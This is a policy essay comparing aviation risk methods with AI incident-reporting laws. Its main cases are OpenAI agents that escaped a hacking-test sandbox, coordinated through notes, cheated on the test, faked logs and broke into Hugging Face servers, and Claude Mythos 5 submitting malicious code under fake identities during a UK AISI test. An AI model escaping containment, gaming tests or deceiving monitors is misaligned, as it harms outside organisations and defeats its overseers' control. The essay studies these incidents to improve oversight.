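Aviation regulators base the time allowed for a fix on how much harm the fault is likely to do in the meantime, whereas a nuclear contractor gets roughly the same number of days to resolve a doubtful safety analysis whether the problem is large or small. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of airplane before airlines can fly it. If a fault appears in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that might require airlines to inspect a part, replace it or stop flying the airplane.

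### The legal test

Under section 39.5 of the US rules, printed in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product, such as an airplane or an engine, and that the same condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. A wrench that a mechanic leaves inside one wing meets only the first condition, while a bracket that cracks because of its shape meets both, since it is probably cracking across the fleet. Neither condition requires an accident, and the rule sets no numerical threshold for "unsafe".

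The European Union's equivalent, rule 21.A.3B, has nearly the same two conditions, but its guidance explains in more detail what counts as unsafe. Events that could kill people or greatly reduce an airplane's safety margins count, unless someone shows that their probability is within the limit set for certification. An EU finding that a condition is unsafe therefore depends partly on whether a certification claim still holds.

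### From smoke in the cabin to a directive

FAA's internal order *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* sets out the steps between an event and a directive. FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* (2011) contains the calculations for large airplanes. A revised draft of the handbook was open for public comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a post by MARPA, a trade association for makers of aircraft parts.

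The draft works through a fictional case in which a control unit for an airplane's passenger entertainment system gives off smoke and sparks. The manufacturer reports it to the FAA, as the law requires, and an FAA engineer finds eight earlier cases in which the same capacitor short-circuited. This time the fault burned through a metal case that was supposed to contain any fire, though nobody was hurt.

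Engineers first screen the report by asking whether the hazard is urgent, whether an existing directive already covers it and whether the risk is negligible. They can ignore an outcome with a probability below 1 in 100 billion. The FAA keeps reports of negligible events to look for trends, and engineers can reassess an event if new information suggests a higher risk.

If the hazard is urgent, the FAA can issue an emergency directive first and do the full analysis afterwards. Otherwise the engineer calculates the risk. A result above two-thirds of the FAA's guideline goes to a Corrective Action Review Board, which includes at least three other engineers and people who know how the airplane is built and flown. Before the board meets, a specialist who didn't do the analysis has to check its assumptions.

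If the board takes no action on a risk above the guideline, a manager must sign a memo accepting that risk. The European Code for AI models requires no such record when a developer leaves its safety argument unchanged. If the board chooses a directive, the FAA usually proposes it for public comment, and engineers later check fleet data to see whether the fix worked.

Some manufacturers do the risk analysis themselves under an agreement with the FAA, which must review it but can decide how closely. These manufacturers benefit from a low risk estimate, so the independent check before the board meeting matters most in these cases.

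### Fleet risk and individual risk

Fleet risk is the total harm that a fault is likely to do over some period. For a part that fails at a constant rate, the formula is:

fleet risk = *F* × *U* × *N* × *T* × *C* × *I*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the entertainment unit |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | How often the fault occurs | 9 times in 8.64 million flight hours, or 1.04 per million |
| *U* | Hours each airplane flies per day | 2.1 |
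| *N* | Average number of airplanes | 335 |
| *T* | Days until the fleet retires | 12,053 (33 years) |
| *C* | Chance that the fault leads to a crash | 0.005 |
| *I* | Average share of people aboard who die in such a crash | 0.68 |

One short circuit in nine burned through the case. The engineer judges that 1 burn-through in 20 would start a fire the crew couldn't fight, and that 9 such fires in 10 would bring the airplane down. The estimated chance that a short circuit leads to a crash is therefore 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10, or 0.005.

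The fleet will fly about 8.5 million more hours. At the current rate it will have 8.8 more short circuits, which lead to an average of 0.044 crashes. Multiplying by 0.68 gives a fleet risk of 0.030 "weighted events", where one weighted event means the death of everyone aboard one airplane. Each airplane carries 78 people, so this equals 2.3 expected deaths.

Individual risk is one person's chance of being killed per hour of flight, or *F* × *C* × *I*. Here it is about 3.5 in a billion. FAA calculates both kinds of risk without a mandatory fix and again for the period while airlines are making the fix, which it calls the control program. The draft gives these guidelines:

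| Risk | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the fleet's remaining life, without a fix | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events |
| Individual risk without a fix | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Fleet risk during the control program | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events. A third of this for the first response after a catastrophic accident on a passenger flight |
| Individual risk during the control program | Above 1 in 1 million per flight hour, consider urgent action. Above 1 in 100,000, the airplane should not carry airline passengers at all |

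The limit of 3 deaths applies to airplanes that carry 150 people or more, and the limit of 0.02 weighted events applies to smaller ones. The two limits are equivalent at 150 people, since 3 divided by 150 is 0.02. The entertainment unit is over the limit for smaller airplanes, at 0.030 weighted events, but its 2.3 deaths would be under the limit for larger ones. Without the limit on weighted events, the FAA would tolerate more crashes from a small airplane because each crash kills fewer people.

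The individual risk guideline protects people who fly on rare airplanes. If only five airplanes have a dangerous fault, the expected number of deaths may be tiny even though they are too dangerous to board. In the entertainment unit example, by contrast, the individual risk is less than 4% of the guideline, but the fleet will fly for so long that the total risk is too high and FAA should require a fix.

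FAA's draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, which accompanies the handbook, treats the calculated risk as one of several factors in deciding whether a condition is unsafe. But under the order, decisions that go against the guidelines are expected to be rare. Before the first handbook, engineers assessed most faults in large airplanes by judgement, without a formal method.

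### How the risk sets the deadline

To find the time available for a fix, engineers divide the fleet limit for the control program by the risk that builds up each day:

days available = limit ÷ (*F* × *U* × *N* × *C* × *I*)

With the 562 airplanes now flying, the entertainment unit adds about 0.0000042 weighted events a day. At that rate, the total would reach 0.02 in about 4,800 days, or 13 years. The draft gives 400 days, which doesn't follow from its inputs. If the fault were ten times as likely to cause a crash, the airlines would have a tenth of the time.

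The manufacturer needs one year to prepare replacement circuit boards and wants to give airlines two more years to install them. If airlines work at a steady pace, the average airplane will wait two years, which adds 0.003 weighted events. This is well within the limit, so the plan is acceptable. But the FAA treats the limit as a maximum and still expects airlines to replace the boards as soon as reasonably practical, for example at the next suitable maintenance visit.

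If the FAA learns late in the program that the risk is much higher than it thought, it should consider an interim measure, such as repeated inspections. A senior manager must also be told that the FAA is temporarily accepting the extra risk.

This method has the same weakness as the rule on disclosing cyberattacks to investors. The control program starts when the board decides the condition is unsafe, so the risk to passengers during a slow investigation doesn't count against the allowance.

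### Changing one uncertain input

The draft puts the odds that a burn-through starts an uncontrollable fire at 1 in 20 in the text but 1 in 4 in the worksheet. One is presumably a mistake, but the difference is a good test of the method. The table adds a more optimistic guess of 1 in 50.

| Chance of an uncontrollable fire | Fleet risk (weighted events) | Compared with the guideline | Consequence |
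|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.012 | 0.6 times | The risk alone doesn't send the case to the board |
| 1 in 20 | 0.030 | 1.5 times | Fix needed, with about 4,800 days available |
| 1 in 4 | 0.150 | 7.5 times | Fix needed, with about 960 days available |

The result crosses the guideline when the odds of a burn-through starting such a fire are 1 in 30. An engineer therefore has to tell odds of 1 in 20 from 1 in 40 when only one burn-through has ever happened, and it didn't start such a fire.

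The FAA recommends checking an estimate by applying it to the past, but that doesn't help here. We would expect 0.05 fires so far at odds of 1 in 20 and 0.25 at odds of 1 in 4, so a record of no fires is consistent with both. The chance of a burn-through is nearly as uncertain. One burn-through in nine cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true chance anywhere from 0.3% to 48%, which would put the fleet risk between 0.0008 and 0.13.

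The FAA tells engineers to use their best estimate rather than a deliberately cautious one, because exaggerating one risk could draw staff away from a worse one. For a failure that has never occurred in *n* flight hours, the draft suggests a rate of 0.693/*n*, less than a quarter of the 3/*n* that the rule of three gives. The lower figure makes sense for ranking hazards but would be a poor basis for a safety claim, since the true rate could easily be higher.

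The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that neither the handbook nor the order explained how to account for uncertainty in decisions. The National Academies also learned that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. The order and the draft handbook now recommend repeating the calculation with high and low values when an input is very uncertain, but they leave the board to decide what to do when the guideline falls between the two results.

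### Why certification uses a different number

Before certification, a manufacturer must show that each catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about once per billion flight hours. The figure comes from allowing one catastrophic failure of an airplane's systems per 10 million hours and dividing that rate among an assumed 100 ways it could happen.

The entertainment unit leads to a crash about 5 times in a billion flight hours, using the 1 in 20 odds. If the manufacturer had claimed that such a fire was extremely improbable, the claim would now be in serious doubt. Yet nobody would need to ground the airplane, because the individual risk is far below the level for urgent action. That level is 1 in a million per flight hour, about a thousand times the certification figure. (The comparison is rough, because one figure counts a person's chance of dying and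 the other counts crashes.)

One reason for the gap is that fixing a drawing before certification costs a manufacturer much less than replacing a part in hundreds of airplanes, and grounding a fleet strands passengers. Another is that the certification figure has to hold for decades, while a control program is temporary. The higher risk still adds up quickly. Flying 500 hours at a risk of one in a million per hour carries as much total risk as flying 500,000 hours at one in a billion, which is several airplanes' lifetimes.

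The limit on fleet risk can be stricter than the certification figure, which is a rate and so doesn't depend on how many airplanes the manufacturer sells. Suppose 2,000 jets, each carrying 180 people, will fly a total of 150 million more hours. A fault that causes one crash per billion hours would lead to an average of 0.15 crashes. If 68% of those aboard died, that would be about 18 deaths, or six times the guideline.

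The FAA separates decisions about the fleet from the question of whether the certification claim was right. The draft handbook tells engineers not to use its method to validate or invalidate an earlier certification. But the order requires them to share what they learn about flight controls and pilots' responses with certification staff, who can then check and correct their own assumptions.

Events in service can also change the certification rules. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made the required assessments more comprehensive and consistent, partly to reduce the risk of accidents and incidents like earlier ones.

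### What would replace flight hours for AI?

An AI developer could count tasks. In an invented example, an agent that maintains customers' computer networks has wrongly deleted a live database 6 times in 3 million tasks. One customer in 20 has no working backup and would lose an average of $500,000 from a deletion. The agent does 50,000 tasks a day, so it deletes a database every ten days on average, and the expected loss is $2,500 a day. If the developer has set a limit of $100,000 on the expected loss before a fix is in place, it has 40 days to make the fix.

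Airlines add airplanes slowly, but use of an AI product can grow very fast. If the number of tasks doubles every month, the developer reaches the limit after about 28 days. The developer would need to recalculate the deadline as the product grows.

Tasks also vary more than flight hours do. The developer should count only tasks in which the agent has permission to delete data, because including the rest would make the agent's record look better than it is, just as counting conversations about recipes did for the ransomware chatbot.

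A similar calculation could cover some failed safeguards. The FAA's draft gives the example of an emergency exit that won't open. The faulty exit doesn't cause a fire, but more people die if there is one, so engineers count only the additional deaths. A monitor that misses an agent's harmful actions is much like the faulty exit. To calculate the added risk, the developer would need to know how often the agent attempts something harmful, which is hard to find out because the monitor didn't flag those attempts.

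### Copies and attackers

Each capacitor wears and fails separately, so nine short circuits are fairly independent pieces of evidence. But every copy of an AI model has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If one copy has a dangerous tendency, the others have it too, although they may run with different instructions, tools and permissions. The second half of the legal test is therefore nearly always met for AI.

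Under the draft handbook, when a design error is present in every airplane, engineers count how often something else in the chain of events happens, such as the conditions that make the error dangerous. An AI developer could likewise count how often users give the model inputs that trigger the fault.

The harder problem is that the same input can reach every copy at once. Suppose one fault destroys a single customer's database each year. Another does nothing until a popular program changes its file format, then destroys 10,000 databases in a day. The chance of that change in any year is 1 in 10,000. Both faults destroy an average of one database a year, so their fleet risk is identical, but only the second could overwhelm everyone who repairs databases. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 was a failure of this kind. An AI developer would need a separate limit on the harm that could happen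 in a single day.

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can often change every copy within hours, while an aircraft fix may have to wait for airlines to order parts and schedule repairs. The developer should therefore rarely need a deadline measured in years for a fix.

Attackers make the method even less reliable, because they look for the rare input that causes a failure and then use it repeatedly. Once such an input is public, as with the chatbot's ransomware prompt, the past rate gives little guidance. A small fleet risk may only mean that no attacker has tried yet.

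The FAA's order makes the risk calculation optional for directives about deliberate electronic attacks on aircraft systems, because a higher-level policy has already settled that the FAA should issue such directives. The difficulty of predicting attackers would be a good reason to make the same exception for AI, though the order doesn't mention that difficulty.

Numerical limits would work best for accidents that are fairly common, cause limited harm and leave a record, such as agents deleting files or falsely reporting that they have tested software. They could also work for robots and vehicles, which have operating hours as airplanes do. They would work badly for a model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test, because the developer would be measuring the wrong rate. For a catastrophe that has never happened, most of the probabilities in the chain of events would be guesses,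 like the odds of a cabin fire, and there would be no fleet history to correct them.

For those risks, a developer could follow the FAA's treatment of electronic attacks more closely. Even when engineers skip the calculation, they must take the problem and their proposed fix to the review board, which must record its decision.

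## Severity thresholds and the Hugging Face breach

Aviation regulators act on the harm a fault is likely to do, but the main laws on AI incidents in the United States and the EU usually require a developer to report an incident only after it has done a certain kind or amount of harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said the breach fell below their reporting threshold. OpenAI reported it to the EU, and commentators disagree about whether it had to.

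### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released.

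The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service. Others soon do the same. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access. |
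| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the package service. OpenAI discovers that someone has taken administrator control of it, and shuts it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after making repairs. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
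| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity in its own network, connects it to Hugging Face a day later, and goes public the day after that. |

The agents were trying to cheat on their test, and guessed that Hugging Face might be storing the answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198. About 1,200 agents found the improvised message board and 700 joined the attack, according to an outside investigation described by the news site Mission Local.

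The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it told the police. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents also used four accounts on four other outside services. Neither company reported any injuries.

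Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, but the company couldn't tell whose model had attacked it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents only because they had resumed attacking OpenAI's network and set off an alarm there three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

### California and New York

SB 53, a Californian law in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law has a four-part definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025):

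| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at a model's weights without permission in a way that "results in death or bodily injury" | No injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | No sign of harm on that scale |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no injury |
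| A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". This is clearly right for the first three parts but less clear for the fourth. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But only the fourth part has an exclusion, and it covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, whereas ExploitGym tests hacking.

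The outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like using deception to subvert monitoring. Their report came out more than two weeks after the hearing, so the officials may not have known about the faked logs at the time. California could still argue that the breach didn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI has called the breach a "warning shot" for the world.

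New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), so it didn't apply in July. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's four-part definition almost word for word. Its deadline is better because a company can't gain time by putting off the decision that a critical safety incident has occurred. A developer has 72 hours from making that determination, or from learning enough to form "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

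An earlier version of the New York law would probably have covered the breach. An event was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the examples included a model escaping and the loss of human control. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, a spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that hadn't yet led to harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The earlier test was based on evidence of risk, which is much closer to what a safety reviewer needs to know.

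### The EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
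- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The intrusion at Hugging Face doesn't fit any of these neatly. Taking private data might come under fundamental rights, and damage to a company's servers might count as harm to property if it was serious enough. The Code of Practice is more helpful because it sets a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches:

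| What the model led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July under the second row. The Code allows twice as long to report a death as to report a breach, presumably because a breach may still be spreading.

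Two provisions suggest that OpenAI didn't have to report at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market. The model mainly responsible was never released. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* also cites Article 2(8), which exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

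Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take the opposite view, that the breach was reportable but future ones may not be. The best argument for a duty to report is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, took part. Its agents reproduced one of the break-ins and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Testing a model already on sale isn't pre-market testing, so neither provision obviously helps OpenAI there.

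On balance, this argument seems right if the harm counts as serious. But it makes the duty to report depend on the less important of the two models. If OpenAI had tested only the research model that week, Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same intrusion, and the EU might have had no right to be told.

OpenAI's decision to report doesn't show that it was required to. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A cautious company may therefore report even when it thinks it doesn't have to. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't settle whether OpenAI had to report either, because it covers high-risk AI systems and leaves out the duty for general-purpose models.

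### Choices in designing a threshold

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and listed seven decisions a designer must make. These include the system's purpose, the types of incident it covers and how far a risk must have materialised. The Hugging Face breach is a good test of the last two.

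A reporting threshold based on actual harm can miss incidents that carried a serious risk. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 escapes do less than $10 million of damage and the other one does $2 billion. If developers only had to report incidents that did at least $1 billion of damage, there is about a 90% chance that a regulator would hear about none of the first 100 escapes. Yet each escape had a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $2 billion of damage, which is an expected $2 million from that outcome alone. A threshold based on potential harm would cover all 100, but someone would have to estimate what could have happened, and developers have good reason to estimate low.

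Under SB 53, an injury as minor as a broken finger can make a loss of control reportable, but $900 million of property damage can't. The intrusion itself, in which a stranger's software ran on a company's servers, isn't reportable unless it leads to one of the listed harms. The Code treats a serious breach of security as a separate category. The California law is also inconsistent, because stolen model weights that lead only to property damage count as a critical safety incident in its whistleblower provisions, which FindLaw reproduces, but not in its reporting provisions.

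*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would cover only incidents after deployment. That limit made more sense when a model in testing could do little to outsiders. OpenAI turned off its safeguards against hacking for the test but kept them on for customers, so the sandbox mattered more during the test than after release. California's reporting form already asks whether an incident involved internal use, so the state evidently expected that some would. California also requires large developers to send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If OpenAI reassessed that risk because of the breach, the state should learn of it from those summaries.

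SB 53 counts deaths and damage from "a single incident". In 2026 the public also learned that agents from Anthropic and Meta had got into other organisations' systems, and that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents either. Each was fairly small, but together they are strong evidence that developers' sandboxes are weaker than developers thought. Drug regulators use aggregate analysis to assess such events together, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

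OpenAI had an obvious near miss on 5 July, when it found that its internal package service had been taken over. If California had required a report within 15 days, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, it would have been due on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. Reporting near misses would help other developers and regulators learn from them, but a report to a government would probably have been too slow to prevent this breach, so OpenAI had to work out for itself what the takeover meant.

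### Proposals for wider reporting

The most detailed response to the breach so far is GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026. It recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
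4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. try out legal protection for developers that report early and candidly
7. make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The first two would cover everything from the end of May onwards. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which announced the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out. The seventh comes closest to reassessment, but a developer could fix the package service without asking which of its safety claims had relied on that service.

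The third proposal addresses a gap in the outside investigation. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. Investigators working under those terms can explain a lot about the model, but they can't determine whether the claims about containment and monitoring still hold.

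Voluntary sharing is the main alternative. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but found the details of the agreement's use unclear. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said after the German wiki incident that the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour in training, testing or deployment. Wei and Heim discuss combining a mandatory threshold for some events with a voluntary channel for others. This seems sensible, although companies may not reliably volunteer information about embarrassing near misses.

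California could also revise its definition of a critical safety incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill and now wants SB 53 strengthened. Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires a state department to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions of a frontier model and the two kinds of frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

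### Which claims the breach defeated

OpenAI's accounts don't include a safety case for its hacking tests, but the tests were safe only if certain claims were true. The table gives the first event that should have cast doubt on each claim.

| Claim the tests relied on | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate runs can't communicate. | Agents exchange notes through the package service. | 12–13 May |
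| Agents can't reach the internet unless OpenAI allows it. | They reach it through the package service. | 26 May |
| If agents get out of bounds, staff will recognise the danger and stop the test. | Staff trace an alert to the test and let it run. | 27 June |
| The repairs have closed the way out. | Agents find another way out a day after the tests resume. | 8 July |

Nobody had broken into Hugging Face's servers on any of these dates, but there had been some minor misuse of outsiders' accounts. On 26 May, in unrelated training, agents used the leaked logins of six Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site. That incident falls far short of every legal threshold. But it was nearly as good evidence about containment as the July breach of 41 servers, because it had already disproved the claim that agents can't reach the internet.

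Containment was the most important of these claims because OpenAI relied on it to justify switching off the safeguards against hacking. Once containment failed, OpenAI no longer had that justification. On 21 July, eight weeks after agents first got out, OpenAI still described its tests as running in "a highly isolated environment".

ExploitGym scores are also poor evidence of what one agent can do alone, because many agents got the right answers by cheating and shared what they learned. This undermines any claim that depends on the scores. If the claim is that the model is too weak to be dangerous, cheating produces the safer error, because it makes the model look more capable than it is. The breach itself is a bigger problem for that claim, since the model broke into a real company.

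Suppose OpenAI had used this trigger: "If an agent under test or in training reaches the internet without permission, the head of security reopens the containment claim within one day." It would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, to something an OpenAI team had already seen. The leaders who handled the crash on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and a reopened claim would have given them a record of it.

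That trigger is easy to write in hindsight. In May this was one odd behaviour in a training run, and a review might have ended with a small repair that the agents got around anyway, as they did in July. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Still, a reviewer who reopened the claim would have had to ask whether models could do the same during a hacking test with their safeguards off, which is a much better question than whether anyone had been hurt.

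The decision on 27 June shows the difference most clearly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents it as a missed warning. On-call staff had to decide whether to stop a test while the activity was still inside OpenAI's own network. Their decision may have been defensible given the harm so far, but nobody seems to have had the separate job of deciding whether the agents' behaviour contradicted the reasons for thinking the test was safe.

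Whether an incident crosses a severity threshold also depends on luck. These agents were trying to get the answers to a test. If they had been trying to get something more dangerous, the same containment failure could have done far more damage. California might have received a report in that case, but the safety argument would have needed the same repairs.

### In defence of severity thresholds

Outsiders can check whether an event meets a severity threshold, which is a big advantage over a trigger based on claims. A death or a wrecked server usually leaves evidence that a developer doesn't control. Deciding whether an event has undermined a safety argument takes judgement, and often only the developer has read the argument. This matters for enforcement because New York can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and a court will want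 to know exactly what the developer failed to report. Hochul's complaint about specificity was reasonable, even if the amended law went too far the other way.

Thresholds also limit the number of reports. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. Drug companies afraid to leave anything out sent the FDA mostly useless reports. AI agents try forbidden things constantly during training, and a state office that received a report on each attempt would soon stop reading them. Few people can investigate such incidents, so it makes sense for them to start with the ones that hurt somebody.

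But a threshold can be so high that there are no reports to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "no secret" that no developer met SB 53's thresholds for a report when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If the state receives no reports, it can't easily tell a year without incidents from a year in which companies didn't report them.

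These advantages all apply to reports to outsiders. They are much weaker reasons for using severity to decide what a developer re-examines internally, because a first look may take an engineer an afternoon and no regulator has to read the result. Severity is still useful for deciding how quickly a review must happen and who should do it. In OpenAI's case, the forbidden internet access in May warranted an internal review of the containment claim. The takeover of the package service in July justified a confidential report to a regulator and a halt to hacking tests until someone outside the team had approved the repairs. The intrusion at Hugging Face warranted an investigation by independent investigators who were allowed to examine the safeguards.

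## Finding which safeguard failed: a bow-tie analysis of the UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models can hack when one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project. The project rejected the code and AISI found no real-world harm, so the incident would fall below most severity thresholds. But some of the safeguards around the test failed, others worked, and others were never in place. Each safeguard supports a different claim about why the test was safe, so a reviewer must find out which ones failed before deciding which claims to reopen. Oil and chemical companies use bow-tie diagrams to trace which safeguards failed in an incident.

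### How a bow tie works

In the middle of a bow tie is the moment when people lose control of something dangerous. The threats that could cause it are on the left and its possible consequences are on the right. Lines run from every threat through the middle to every consequence, which gives the diagram its shape. A barrier is a safeguard on one of these lines. Preventive barriers stop a threat from causing the loss of control, and recovery barriers limit the harm afterwards. Here is one line from a bow tie for a fuel tank:

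| Threat | Preventive barriers | Loss of control | Recovery barrier | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pump keeps running when the tank is full | An operator watches a gauge and stops the pump. A separate switch cuts the power. | Fuel overflows | A wall around the tank holds the spill | Fuel reaches a river |

*Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety and the Energy Institute, gives three tests for a barrier:

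- **Effective:** when it works as intended, it can stop the threat or limit the consequence.
- **Independent:** neither the threat nor the failure of another barrier on the same line disables it.
- **Auditable:** someone can check that it is in place and works.

A barrier needs a way to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. A gauge alone isn't effective, but a gauge, an operator and a stop button together make one barrier. Before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff and they let the test run, so detection worked but the decision failed.

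A condition that weakens a barrier, such as dirt on the switch, is called a degradation factor. The company can have someone clean the switch every month, but it shouldn't count the cleaning as another barrier, because the cleaning won't stop the pump if the switch fails.

### From a barrier to a claim

A safety case for the tank would contain claims about each barrier and about the diagram as a whole. What the engineers discover determines which claim they should reopen:

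| Discovery | Claim to reopen |
|---|---|
| The switch doesn't stop the pump. | The switch is effective. |
| One power cut disables both the switch and the operator's gauge. | The two barriers are independent. |
| Nobody has tested the switch for two years. | The evidence that the switch works is up to date. |
| Fuel escapes through a cracked pipe that isn't on the diagram. | The diagram covers every important threat. |

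*The role of safety architectures in aviation safety cases* (2019), by Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Iain Whiteside, extends bow ties into a "safety architecture" that covers a whole system, and pairs it with a structured argument for why people should trust it. The paper's example is an unmanned aircraft mission whose safety case had passed a regulator's review. A view of the whole system is useful because one barrier can appear on several bow ties. If the same radar keeps a drone away from other aircraft and out of closed airspace, its failure should reopen claims about both.

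Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) includes the bow tie among the techniques that AI companies could borrow from other industries.

### The July 2026 test

AISI ran its hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of those actions, in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

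Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. Mythos 5 first tried permitted approaches, which failed, and then concluded that a machine in the test would download software from a particular public repository. The repository's maintainers had nothing to do with the test. The model submitted malicious code to them and used a fake account to vouch for it. An outside developer opened some of the model's other code in a sandbox and warned the maintainers. The maintainers never accepted the change, but the model was still pressing them to when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

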